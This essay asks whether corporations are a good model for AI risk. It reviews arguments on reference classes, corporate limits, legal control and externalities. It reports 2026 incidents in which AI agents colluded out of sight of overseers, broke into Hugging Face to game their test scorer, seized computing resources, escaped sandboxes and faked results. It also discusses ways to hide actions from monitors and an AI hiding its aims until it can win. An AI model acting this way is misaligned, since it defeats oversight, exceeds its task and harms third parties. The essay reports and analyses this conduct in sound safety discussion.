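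Even these figures make the record look more reassuring than it is, because most of the 424 years provide little evidence about the risk. A trading company with sailing ships and cannon couldn't have killed everyone even if it had tried. If only the last 80 years count, the upper limit rises to nearly 4% a year, or about 98% over a century.

We could instead count each company separately. If an average of a million companies existed at any one time, the record would contain 424 million company-years. By the rule of three, the risk from a single company would then be at most about 7 in a billion per year. Someone who wanted to play down the danger of AI might prefer this way of counting because the result looks far more reassuring.

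But dividing the risk among companies doesn't change the total risk to humanity. Multiplying 7 in a billion by a million companies gives 0.7% a year again. The smaller figure measures the danger from one company, and a similarly small figure for one AI system would be little comfort if we expected millions of them. The calculation also counts every company, even a corner bakery, as a separate test of whether companies can destroy the world, although all the companies in a given year share the same technology and much the same laws.

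The result depends almost entirely on the *reference class*, the set of cases we count as relevant. Someone who expects AI systems to be like ordinary companies can count hundreds of millions of cases, while someone who expects them to be able to overpower humanity can't count any, because no company has ever been able to do that. They could agree about every event since 1602 and still disagree about what the record implies for AI. To settle this, they would have to return to the third premise and argue about how powerful AI will become.

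### Why nobody could have recorded an extinction

Humanity's survival alongside corporations is also difficult to use as evidence that they are safe, because nobody could have observed a different outcome. If a company had wiped out humanity in 1850, no one would be here to observe it. Philosophers call this an *observer selection effect*.

If companies posed a 0.7% risk of human extinction a year on each of a hundred Earths, only about five would still have people after 424 years. Historians on those five would report that no company had ever caused human extinction, and some might conclude that companies were safe.

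People disagree about how much this should worry us. Suppose we add another hundred Earths where companies pose no risk. There would then be about 105 inhabited Earths, and 100 of them would be safe. A historian who didn't know which kind she lived on could reasonably bet on the safe kind at odds of 20 to 1. If this reasoning is right, survival is evidence of safety after all, and the earlier calculations still hold. A well-known example supports this view. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have observed anything if they had hit him.

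Others think the historian should take her own existence as given. She would then be certain to find a clean record on either kind of Earth, so finding one is no evidence of which kind she is on. On this view, the 424 years provide no reassurance about extinction.

Smaller catastrophes largely avoid this problem because they leave survivors. If a company had killed a tenth of humanity, or had permanently taken over the world's governments, people would still be around to write about it. Companies have done great harm in other ways, but none has done either of these things. That is probably better evidence that companies are not an existential threat than the absence of an extinction. This kind of evidence would be reassuring about AI only if AI disasters also came in a range of sizes and the smaller ones generally happened first. A system that hid its aims until it was sure of winning might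 cause no small disasters beforehand.

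## The limits that hold corporations back, and whether AI shares them

People trust companies not to destroy the world mainly because they know what limits companies. On many problems, a company can do no better than its cleverest employee, and it is slow to react. Its employees have lives outside work, its rivals are about as capable as it is, and nobody can copy a good firm at will. Anyone reassured by the comparison is assuming that these limits, or equally effective ones, would also apply to AI.

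Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study how to align AI, disputed this in an essay comparing corporations with superintelligences. He asked which of the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous are also found in companies. Like Bostrom, he concluded that companies outdo individuals only at some kinds of work. He argued that people who call superintelligence no more dangerous than a corporation are assuming that anything with a precedent is harmless. By that reasoning, a supernova would be safe because people have long lived with hot things such as stoves, even though people survive stoves because stoves are small and can be turned off.

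Yudkowsky's charge doesn't touch anyone who can show that what restrains companies would restrain AI too.

### A ceiling on strategic thinking

Yudkowsky uses aircraft design as an example of what companies do well. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because the work divides into wings, engines, electronics and thousands of smaller jobs. Chess doesn't divide like this. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played a game over the internet against everyone who wanted to join, with the crowd voting on each move, and Kasparov won. Yudkowsky also imagined a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. It could have let its strongest player play, but it probably wouldn't have played much better than that person, so it would have lost to the world champion.

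A vote among strangers is a poor model of a company, which would hire grandmasters and put the best one in charge. But the company would then play about as well as that grandmaster. Yudkowsky thought business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and noted that outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following.

In his video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles estimates how much a team can gain when it can't divide the work. In his model, every member proposes a complete plan and the team uses the best one. One person's plans score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of them fall between 80 and 120. If the members' plans are independent, the best of *n* plans scores 100 + 20*e* on average, where *e* is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. For two people,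 *e* is about 0.56, so the better of their plans averages about 111.

| People in the team | Average score of the best plan | Figure Miles gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 107 |
| 100 | 150 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | about 135 |
| 7 billion | 228 | none |

Miles's figures for teams do not match the spread he stated. They would fit a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12, so he may have simulated a narrower spread than he announced. His conclusion still holds when the figures are corrected, because the first hundred people raise the score by 50 points and the next nine hundred by only 15. Even all of humanity, a case he left viewers to work out, would reach only about 228.

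The team of 1,000 still does much better than one person. Its best plan almost always scores above 149, and one person scores that high less than once in a hundred attempts. But the team can never use a plan that no human could have thought of.

Miles thought even this was too generous to companies. People who went to the same business schools tend to have the same ideas. If half the variance in their plans comes from what they have in common, the average for 1,000 people falls from 165 to about 146. The team must also recognize the best plan when it sees it. If the person choosing misjudges each plan by about as much as independent plans differ, that error alone would also lower the average from 165 to about 146. A team with both problems would average about 126, little better than five independent people who could reliably spot their best idea.

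For some plans, the problem is worse than an occasional misjudgement. In 2016 the computer program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake. The move, now famous as move 37, more or less won the game. Miles argued that a company playing Go would never have made it, because even if someone had suggested it, the people in charge would almost certainly have turned it down.

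Software doesn't have to share either limit. Hiring more people only gives a company more draws from the same distribution, but AI developers can raise the average by building a better model. A system whose ordinary plans scored 170 would beat the team of 1,000 more often than not.

AI may already be close to this in parts of mathematics. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, with the help of a research version of Anthropic's Claude. The communities behind Lean, a computer proof checker, said they had verified it. It is unclear how many of the ideas came from Claude. But using Lean avoids part of Miles's second limit, because it can confirm a proof step by step even if no mathematician would have thought the approach promising.

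Nobody has comparable software for checking a business plan or a military campaign, so people still have to judge strategies largely by whether they sound right. This protects them only as long as somebody has to approve the plan. An AI agent with permission to act, or a company that has handed its managers' decisions to AI, can carry out a strategy that looks wrong to people, as move 37 did.

### Slow reactions

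Miles also distinguished two kinds of speed. *Throughput* is how much work a system completes in a given time, and *latency* is how long a single item takes. A disk sent by post has high throughput because it can hold an enormous amount of data, but high latency because nothing arrives for days. A dial-up connection has low latency but also low throughput, since the first part of a file arrives almost at once and the rest takes a very long time.

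Like a disk sent by post, a company can handle a lot at once but is slow to respond. Ten people can add up a list of a thousand numbers much faster than one person, because each can take a hundred of them. Ten people are little help with a simulation in which every step depends on the result of the one before. A company can't react faster than the people in it, and usually reacts much more slowly, because they have to agree on what to do. Miles thought this slowness was a big part of why people can control companies, since even governments are sometimes quick enough to deal with them.

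AI software could have high throughput and low latency at once, a combination no general intelligence has ever had. Even *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment*, which supports comparing AI to companies, lists faster thinking as one of the most likely and most concerning differences between them.

Faster thinking doesn't speed up everything. A system that needs a new chip factory must wait for people to build it, and one testing a drug must wait to see whether patients get better. People would have much less time to respond to something that takes place entirely on computers, such as hacking or financial trading.

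### Staff, rivals and copies

A company also needs the cooperation of people who want things besides its success. Yudkowsky pointed out that even tobacco companies, which have treated outsiders terribly, consist entirely of people who might object to being turned into paperclips. Employees' self-interest also restrains companies. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the shareholders would get much of the benefit, while the employees who arranged it would risk prison. An AI system has no such members unless its makers build in something similar.

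A company also struggles to get far ahead of everyone else, because its rivals, its suppliers and the government all consist of people who think at the same speed and are about as clever. Yudkowsky feared that AI might not face this limit. Suppose the leading project is two months ahead when its system becomes able to improve itself. If that system thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, it can do more than 160 years' worth of thinking before the second project reaches the same point. This matters only if a shortage of thinking holds up progress. If the system has to wait weeks for each experiment on a limited supply of chips, a two-month lead may be a much smaller advantage.

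Good firms are hard to copy as well. A restaurant's success may depend on its chef, on cooks who have worked together for years and on habits that nobody has written down, so a second branch is often worse than the first. Developers can copy a trained AI model exactly and run as many copies as their computers can handle. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could make copies of itself that cooperated perfectly. But identical copies don't always cooperate, since two copies of the same chess program will still play to win against each other.

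### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 several of these restraints failed at the same time. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and that about 700 of these took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

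OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and to pass the test they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that calling such agents "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism. That is a fair complaint about the headlines, but whether anything limits what the agents do matters whatever we call them.

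The agents reacted much faster than people did. More than fifty were using the message board within a few hours of the first message, and on 11 July hundreds of them switched to the attack within a day. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. Wijk and colleagues think the attack had lost momentum by 12 July because many agents had reached the end of their runs and the rest had found little of use, neither of which depended on anyone noticing the attack.

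Better monitoring could narrow this gap. In its account of the incident, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". These safeguards would have to be software, and people would have to trust them. Trust was already a problem for the investigators, who had so much material that they relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of it. The model made errors that they thought a reasonable person with enough time would mostly have avoided. Copies of it had also joined the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them.

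Few of the agents held back as employees might have. Of the 533 active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task, but they were inclined to help their "peers". Some even gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. An employee who refuses might be the only person who knows how to run the laboratory, but hundreds of nearly identical agents could carry on without this one.

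This may be partly a fault of training. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which could explain why they were so helpful. If so, developers might be able to train agents to refuse more often. Such training would be a substitute for the private lives of employees, but it is untested, and any flaw in it would affect every copy of an agent.

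About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model. The investigators doubted that a single agent of similar ability could have done some of what these copies did together, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. They still fell well short of Yudkowsky's perfect cooperation, because conflicts sometimes stopped them from coordinating. Nearly all the other attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents based on different models could work together too. If this happens easily, competing AI systems will restrain one another less than competing companies do. However, both models came from OpenAI, and a rival developer's system might not have joined in.

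At least two developers are near the front. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said in November that both companies had unreleased models more capable than anything on the market, according to an Axios investigation reported by Exame. No developer seems to have used AI to turn a small lead into a huge one yet, either. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI may help discover better ways of training models as early as 2027. But he attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation.

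The incident was not typical. The agents were taking a hacking test, OpenAI had deliberately turned off some of the usual safeguards, and the impossible tasks encouraged cheating. But smaller failures are fairly common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

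### The power to switch AI off

Nobody can freeze a company's staff for 11 days and then have them carry on as if nothing had happened, but OpenAI did roughly this to its most capable models in September 2026. It resumed both training and internal use of the models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to agents that probed government sites. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks over the summer while it strengthened its security and monitoring.

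The pause is good evidence that owners could still stop their systems, and in this respect AI is easier to control than a company. But an owner has to know that something is wrong before stopping a system, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to find out. The owner must also control the computers the system runs on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that the agents behind the July attack had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, Hindustan Times reported. If agents copied themselves to computers elsewhere, a pause at OpenAI would not stop them.

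OpenAI used the September pause to look for ways this could happen. It set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The company fixed these and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. However, METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

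Owners must also be willing to stop. In September, OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also delayed the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and smaller research projects continued (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

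These decisions were voluntary, and a developer that stops alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Pachocki proposed in November that all developers stay below a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better, but his proposal did not commit anyone. Deciding to stop in time may also become harder, because more capable systems can be harder to monitor, as OpenAI acknowledged in September.

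The table sets out how far each restraint applied to AI systems at the start of December 2026.

| Restraint | Why it works on companies | Whether it holds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on strategic thinking | A team can do no better than the best idea one of its members has | Not in principle. AI may be near or past the best people in parts of mathematics, but it still makes poor judgements in open-ended work |
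| Need to recognize a good idea | The people in charge turn down plans that look like mistakes | Only where a person has to approve the plan |
| Slow reaction | A company can't react faster than its people, so governments can keep up | No, if everything happens on computers. Monitoring software could help if people can trust it |
| Members with lives of their own | Staff refuse orders, leak secrets and fear prison | Weakly. More than 90% of the agents active during the main Hugging Face attack joined in, though at least one refused |
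| Rivals of equal ability | Other companies and governments can resist any one firm | Partly. Leading developers have rivals, but their systems might cooperate, or one might pull far ahead |
| Difficulty of copying | A firm's skill depends on particular people and unwritten habits | No. Developers can copy a model exactly, though the copies don't always coordinate well |
| Owners who can stop it | Shareholders can close a company, though usually slowly | Yes so far, if they notice the problem, control the computers and are willing to stop |

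## The argument that law can control AI as it controls companies

Most restraints on companies, such as their slow reactions and the difficulty of copying them, arose by accident. Law is an exception, because people wrote it partly to control powerful organizations, and they can write more of it. This is the basis for the most hopeful version of the deflationary use, the argument that societies already use law to steer non-human agents richer and more capable than any individual, so they should be able to steer AI systems in much the same way.

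### LeCun's case

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made this argument in a public debate on Facebook in September 2019. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell replied that an AI system could be dangerous without any such drive. He described a simple model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can switch off the person first, the best plan for fetching coffee includes switching off the person.

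LeCun thought that people clever enough to build such a machine would not be stupid enough to give it that goal without safeguards. He also said that people had been correcting misaligned goals for millennia. Parents teach their children how to behave, and laws change what adults try to achieve. Someone who wants money but fears prison acquires the further goal of not stealing. He said societies do the same to "super-human and super-intelligent entities, such as corporations and governments". He admitted that this sometimes fails, and called such failures a more immediate existential threat than AI. He expected machines to be easier to control, because engineers can rewrite a machine's goals directly, while a law can only change a company's incentives.

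Both sides used Facebook as evidence. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw these changes as the ordinary correction of bad side effects. Russell thought the case proved his point, because the designers had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people. They had managed to replace that goal, but he added that nobody could switch the platform off because it belonged to a profit-seeking corporation.

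Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, tried to find common ground. He agreed that people have more control over machines than over one another. But he thought correction had worked in the past partly because weak agents' mistakes did limited, local damage. More powerful agents can exploit gaps in the rules more easily, and each gap does more damage, so there is less time to react.

LeCun returned to the subject in a 2023 Twitter exchange with Yudkowsky, citing corporate law as a reason to think people can align superhuman entities. Yudkowsky doubted that companies are superhuman in the way that matters. LeCun also wrote that the worst that could happen was that engineers would fail to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". Some critics took him to mean that AI posed no risk at all. One commenter read him more charitably, as expecting people to see a threat coming and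 stop. On that reading, the dispute is about how much warning people will get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop.

The events of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily held back models, as LeCun would have predicted, but OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face attack.

### Filling the gaps in a contract

LeCun was relying on people to correct a machine's goals as problems appear. Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the rewards designers set for an AI system with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything and courts can't verify everything. Even a promise to deliver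 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Rewards for AI have gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. Tying people's rewards more closely to what we can measure doesn't always help either. A garage that pays its mechanics for each repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones.

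Contracts between people work even though they leave things out, because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose you hire someone to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around this one anyway. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that such a robot needs to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and to rate those actions lower. A fixed rule against breaking vases wouldn't be enough, because breaking one might be acceptable if the boxes held medical equipment that patients needed urgently.

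LeCun was therefore right that law can correct a badly specified goal, but it corrects the worker's goal because she already understands what other people expect and has something to fear. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that external penalties "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context", and hope that designers can build in something like guilt instead. Companies offer little guidance on how to do that, because they employ people who can already feel guilt.

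Rewriting a machine's goals may also be harder than LeCun assumed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system that expects its designers to change its reward may withhold information from them to prevent the change. They compare this to renegotiating a contract, where one party often has to pay the other to accept new terms.

### Hanson's preference for law over shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thought people worried too much about giving robots the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He argued that most people would look for a place where they could prosper and where nobody would rob or kill them, and that hardly any would choose by looking up a survey of the inhabitants' values.

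Hanson applied the same test to robots. While robots are roughly as capable as people, we should want them to be skilled and law-abiding, because they will then be good trading partners. Once they are far more capable, we will be more like someone choosing a country to retire in. We will have few skills to sell, but we could live comfortably on our property if the robots respected it. Hanson thought this could last a long time if robots used the same law among themselves as they used with us. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he accepted that people had some reason to fear robots, but he thought that worrying about differences between their values and ours distracts us from more useful precautions, such as living among them so that many alliances include both people and robots.

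Another advantage of rules is that outsiders can check whether someone is following them. An inspector can find out whether a factory gives its workers their breaks, but would struggle to tell whether its managers have good values.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay replying to Hanson, explains how robots much stronger than people could still uphold a law that protects people. Under law, everyone in a very large group commits to siding with the victim whenever some members attack others. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must then recruit members who hold most of the group's power without being betrayed, and those recruits have to worry that they will be in the next minority to be robbed. None of this depends on kindness, so it could work among robots that don't care about people.

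The essay also says the arrangement could break down if one agent were stronger than everyone else combined, because that agent could ignore the law. A clear dividing line between humans and robots would also be dangerous, because robots could guess which side other robots would take and would have less reason to fear being robbed next. The essay therefore recommends against separate laws for the two groups.

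Agents quickly joined the Hugging Face attack, which is a reason to doubt that AI systems would find it hard to recruit conspirators. However, those agents were trying to cheat on a test, a much smaller aim than overthrowing a legal system, and they had little to lose by taking part.

### When a penalty deters

Hanson's robots obey the law because they would lose by breaking it. Suppose an agent cares only about its average profit, and a violation would gain it 10 but carries a fine of 30. If the authorities have a 50% chance of catching it, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is more than the gain, so the agent will obey. If the chance is 10%, the expected penalty is only 3, and the agent will break the law. The fine deters the violation only if the chance of detection is more than one in three.

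A government could make up for poor detection by raising the fine. With a 10% chance of detection, any fine above 100 would be enough. But the government can't take more than the agent has. If the agent owns 40, its expected loss is at most 0.1 × 40 = 4, however large the fine. More generally, a fine deters only if

*p* × min(*F*, *W*) > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the fine, *W* is the agent's wealth and *G* is its gain from the violation. If the agent owns nothing, *W* is zero and no fine can deter it.

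The first difficulty with applying this to AI is detecting misconduct. Companies keep accounts and employ people who may leak, whereas an AI system can act quickly and may be able to hide what it does. LeCun proposed building defensive AI systems to police the others. He thought a machine built only to neutralize another would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. But Bengio understood Russell to be worried that the defenders might also be misaligned, and would have weapons.

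The authorities also need to identify the culprit. A company has a registered name and address, but most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model, and deleting one copy would not affect the others.

It is also unclear what an AI system could forfeit as a penalty, since it has no bank account and can't go to prison. People could threaten to shut it down, but this would deter it only if it wanted to keep running, in which case it would also have a reason to make itself hard to shut down.

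Legislators need time to amend the law when an agent finds a harmful act that they forgot to prohibit. Companies react slowly, which helps give legislators this time, but governments have still sometimes taken decades to stop a harm. Deterrence through fines also assumes that courts can still enforce them after the crime. An AI system that succeeded in taking over would never pay the fine, so only the risk of failure could deter it.

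Governments can avoid some of these problems by punishing the company that built or runs the system. The company can be found, has assets to lose, and can pay for better monitoring. This is probably a good idea for most kinds of harm, but a company worth 40 can still lose only 40, whether its AI does 50 worth of damage or 50,000. In Lawfare, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems will increasingly be able to cause catastrophes without any human intermediary, so the law will have to govern them directly.

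### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that some AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. The proposal covers artificial general intelligence, by which they mean human-level systems that can pursue long-term plans independently. In a summary published by LawAI, a research institute, they point out that companies and nation-states already have these rights.

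They argue that humans and AI systems will otherwise be in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking even though both would prefer peace. Suppose each side gets 5 from peace and 1 from open conflict, but a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 8 and leaves the other with 0. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, since 8 is more than 5 and 1 is more than 0, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

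According to *Beyond Control*, a reader's summary of the argument, a promise of peace alone wouldn't resolve the conflict. Either side could break a promise that was against its interests, and a slight shift in the balance of power could bring the conflict back. Salib and Goldstein also think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would achieve little.

Trade could change the outcome by making peace more valuable. In the example, attacking a peaceful opponent gains 3 more than keeping the peace. If trade would bring each side an extra 1 every year, four years of it would outweigh that gain. Contracts make trade possible because the two sides can start with small exchanges that require little trust. Rights would also make deterrence easier, because an AI system with property would have something to forfeit.

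This works only while people have something worth buying. The essay replying to Hanson notes that a powerful agent considering one person in isolation would gain by taking their property if it was worth more than the cost of the theft plus anything the person could produce with it. An economist might answer that a less productive party can still gain from trade, because the more productive one can't do everything at once. But an AI system might gain less from that trade than from taking the land and energy that people use. In the example above, attacking becomes the better choice again if trade brings the AI system nothing.

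Property rights could also create problems. An AI system might transfer its money to a copy before a court could seize it. Systems might grow rich and use their wealth to influence the law, as companies do, so that people gradually lose power without anyone breaking a contract. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is mainly meant to prevent violent conflict, and it could do that while making peaceful disempowerment more likely.

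### Building AI to obey the law

Another approach is to build AI systems that follow the law even when nobody could punish them. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) writes that earlier work mostly treated law as a way to penalize misaligned AI. He thinks law can also be used to teach AI how to behave, because statutes and court decisions record how societies have dealt with similar problems between people, in a form that machines can learn from. He lists Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield among his predecessors, along with Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who published *Law-Following AI* in 2025.

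Boeglin imagines a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500, when the best available room costs $1,000. The system has to work out whether the user wants to see the race or would prefer a cheaper room in the next city. Contract law has standards for interpreting such vague instructions. The duties that human agents owe their clients would forbid ChatGPT from choosing a worse room because it earned OpenAI a higher commission. Criminal law would forbid blackmailing the hotelier for a discount, even if the user didn't mind.

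If this worked, AI would be easier to control by law than companies are, because it would obey even when it wouldn't be caught or had nothing to lose. But a system can understand the law without caring about it. In the discussion *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI*, one supporter of a similar proposal concedes that getting an AI system to care about goals it understands may be the hardest part of alignment. More legal training might not have stopped the Hugging Face agents, which already recognized that their attack was unethical.

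A commenter on Hanson's essay questioned why engineers who can make a robot value obeying the law should stop there, since they can presumably give it other values too. One answer is that people disagree about values but have established ways of making laws that bind even those who disagree. Someone who thinks a tax is unjust can still accept that parliament had the authority to impose it.

Boeglin expects critics to object that law is flawed, incomplete, burdensome and human-centric. For a very capable system, incompleteness may be the most serious problem. Legislators can leave many things out because most people won't do something outrageous even when no statute forbids it. Companies already pay lawyers to find loopholes, and a more capable system could probably find many more. It could do enormous harm while obeying every law, and could lawfully campaign against new ones. Legislators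 could close each loophole as they discovered it, but only if the harm was slow and small enough that they could still act.

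## Corporate harm as evidence that misaligned optimizers are dangerous

Companies have long exploited gaps in the law, sometimes with terrible results. Some people who compare AI to corporations treat this record as a warning about AI.

### Machines with human components

Stuart Russell made this argument in a Financial Times interview, republished by the NZ Herald. He suggested thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system that people had given the fixed objective of maximizing profit. "It is a machine that has human components but functions as a machine," he said, and he thought it had outwitted the rest of humanity. He did not want to blame the companies. According to a summary of his BBC lectures, *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, he thought people had written the rules for corporations and should change them.

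Russell's comparison follows from his view of AI. *If We Succeed* (2022) describes a "standard model" in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He thinks a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely. If he is right, an oil company and a dangerous AI system both cause harm by competently pursuing an objective that doesn't fully capture what people want.

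In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) wrote that people had already created "a race of paperclip maximizers" by telling companies to increase profits and shareholder value. His examples include drug companies that sell opioids and internet companies that make addictive products. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, lobbied regulators to limit the warnings that doctors would see and marketed the drug as non-addictive. O'Reilly also argued that the people in charge often fail to restrain a company, even when they try, because companies pay executives and board members partly in stock options, which gives them the same incentive as the company they are supposed to govern.

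An online essay that describes big companies as a rough kind of superintelligence calls its own argument hand-wavy. It uses the argument anyway because more thorough ones are harder to explain, and this one helps persuade relatives at Christmas dinner that a superintelligence wouldn't be friendly by default. The essay does add one useful observation, which is that most people in a company want to treat others well, yet the company often treats them badly, so we can't assume that a system will be good because its parts are.

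### How a missing cost leads to harm

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. Suppose a factory makes a profit of 10*x* − *x*²/2 from producing *x* units, and each unit causes damage worth 6 to people downstream. The next unit adds about 10 − *x* to the factory's profit, so it keeps increasing production until *x* = 10.

| Units produced | Profit | Damage to others | Net gain |
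|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| 8 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | −10 |

The best level for everyone is 4 units, where the net gain, 4*x* − *x*²/2, is highest. The factory's last two units add only 2 to its profit and do 12 worth of damage, but it produces them anyway because the damage doesn't appear in its accounts.

A tax of 6 per unit fixes this. The factory's profit after tax is then 4*x* − *x*²/2, the same as the net gain, so it chooses to make 4 units even though it cares no more about its neighbours than before.

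But the government has to know how large the damage is. If it thinks the damage is only 2 per unit and sets the tax at 2, the factory will produce 8 units and the net gain will disappear. The government must also be able to impose the tax. The factory's profit would fall from 50 to 8, so it would pay up to 42 to stop the tax from passing. The people downstream would gain 60 if the government spent the revenue on them, so in principle they could outspend the factory. If there are a million of them, though, each has so little at stake that most won't even write a letter, and an industry can "outwit" them without being especially clever.

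The damage doesn't have to be a by-product like pollution. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, good engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but they reward the system only for the first two. The site's value is the sum of its scores on all four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100.

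Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with every score at 5. It then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at about 7 and the other two at zero. Anyone who judged the system by its early results would have thought it was a success.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed goal that leaves out something people care about eventually makes them worse off, however well off they were at the start. One condition is that something omitted can get bad enough to outweigh all the gains. For example, the loss would be small if the worst that could happen to a website was a slightly dull selection of posts.

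They also found that people can avoid the loss by watching the results and regularly revising the goal. This works only if the system doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and doesn't stop them from revising its goal. A carbon tax is a revision of this kind. O'Reilly accuses fossil fuel companies, which had early warnings from their own scientists, of denying climate change and hindering the switch to other energy sources.

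Russell prefers machines that never assume they know the whole goal. Suppose a machine must run the factory in everyone's interest, but doesn't know whether each unit does 0 or 12 in damage, which are equally likely. If it has to guess, its best choice is 4 units, for an average net gain of 8. If it can ask first, it will produce 10 units when they are harmless and none when they aren't, for an average net gain of 25, so it has a strong reason to ask. A factory run only for profit would have no such reason, and might benefit if the damage stayed hidden.

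### Ordinary explanations for corporate harm

Running the factory in this example requires no intelligence beyond the ability to notice what is profitable, which weakens the case for treating corporate harm as a warning about AI. Economists have explained pollution by externalities for about a century. Greed explains much of the rest, including why Purdue's owners wanted to sell more OxyContin, without any theory of superintelligence. Russell called the fossil fuel industry "a sort of a superintelligent entity", but it consists of many rival companies, some of them state-owned, and it succeeded partly because people like cheap petrol and warm houses.

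Russell could reply that people who blame externalities already agree with him about the mechanism, since they also think the factory does harm because its goal leaves out the damage. He would have to drop the word "superintelligent", but his argument doesn't depend on it.

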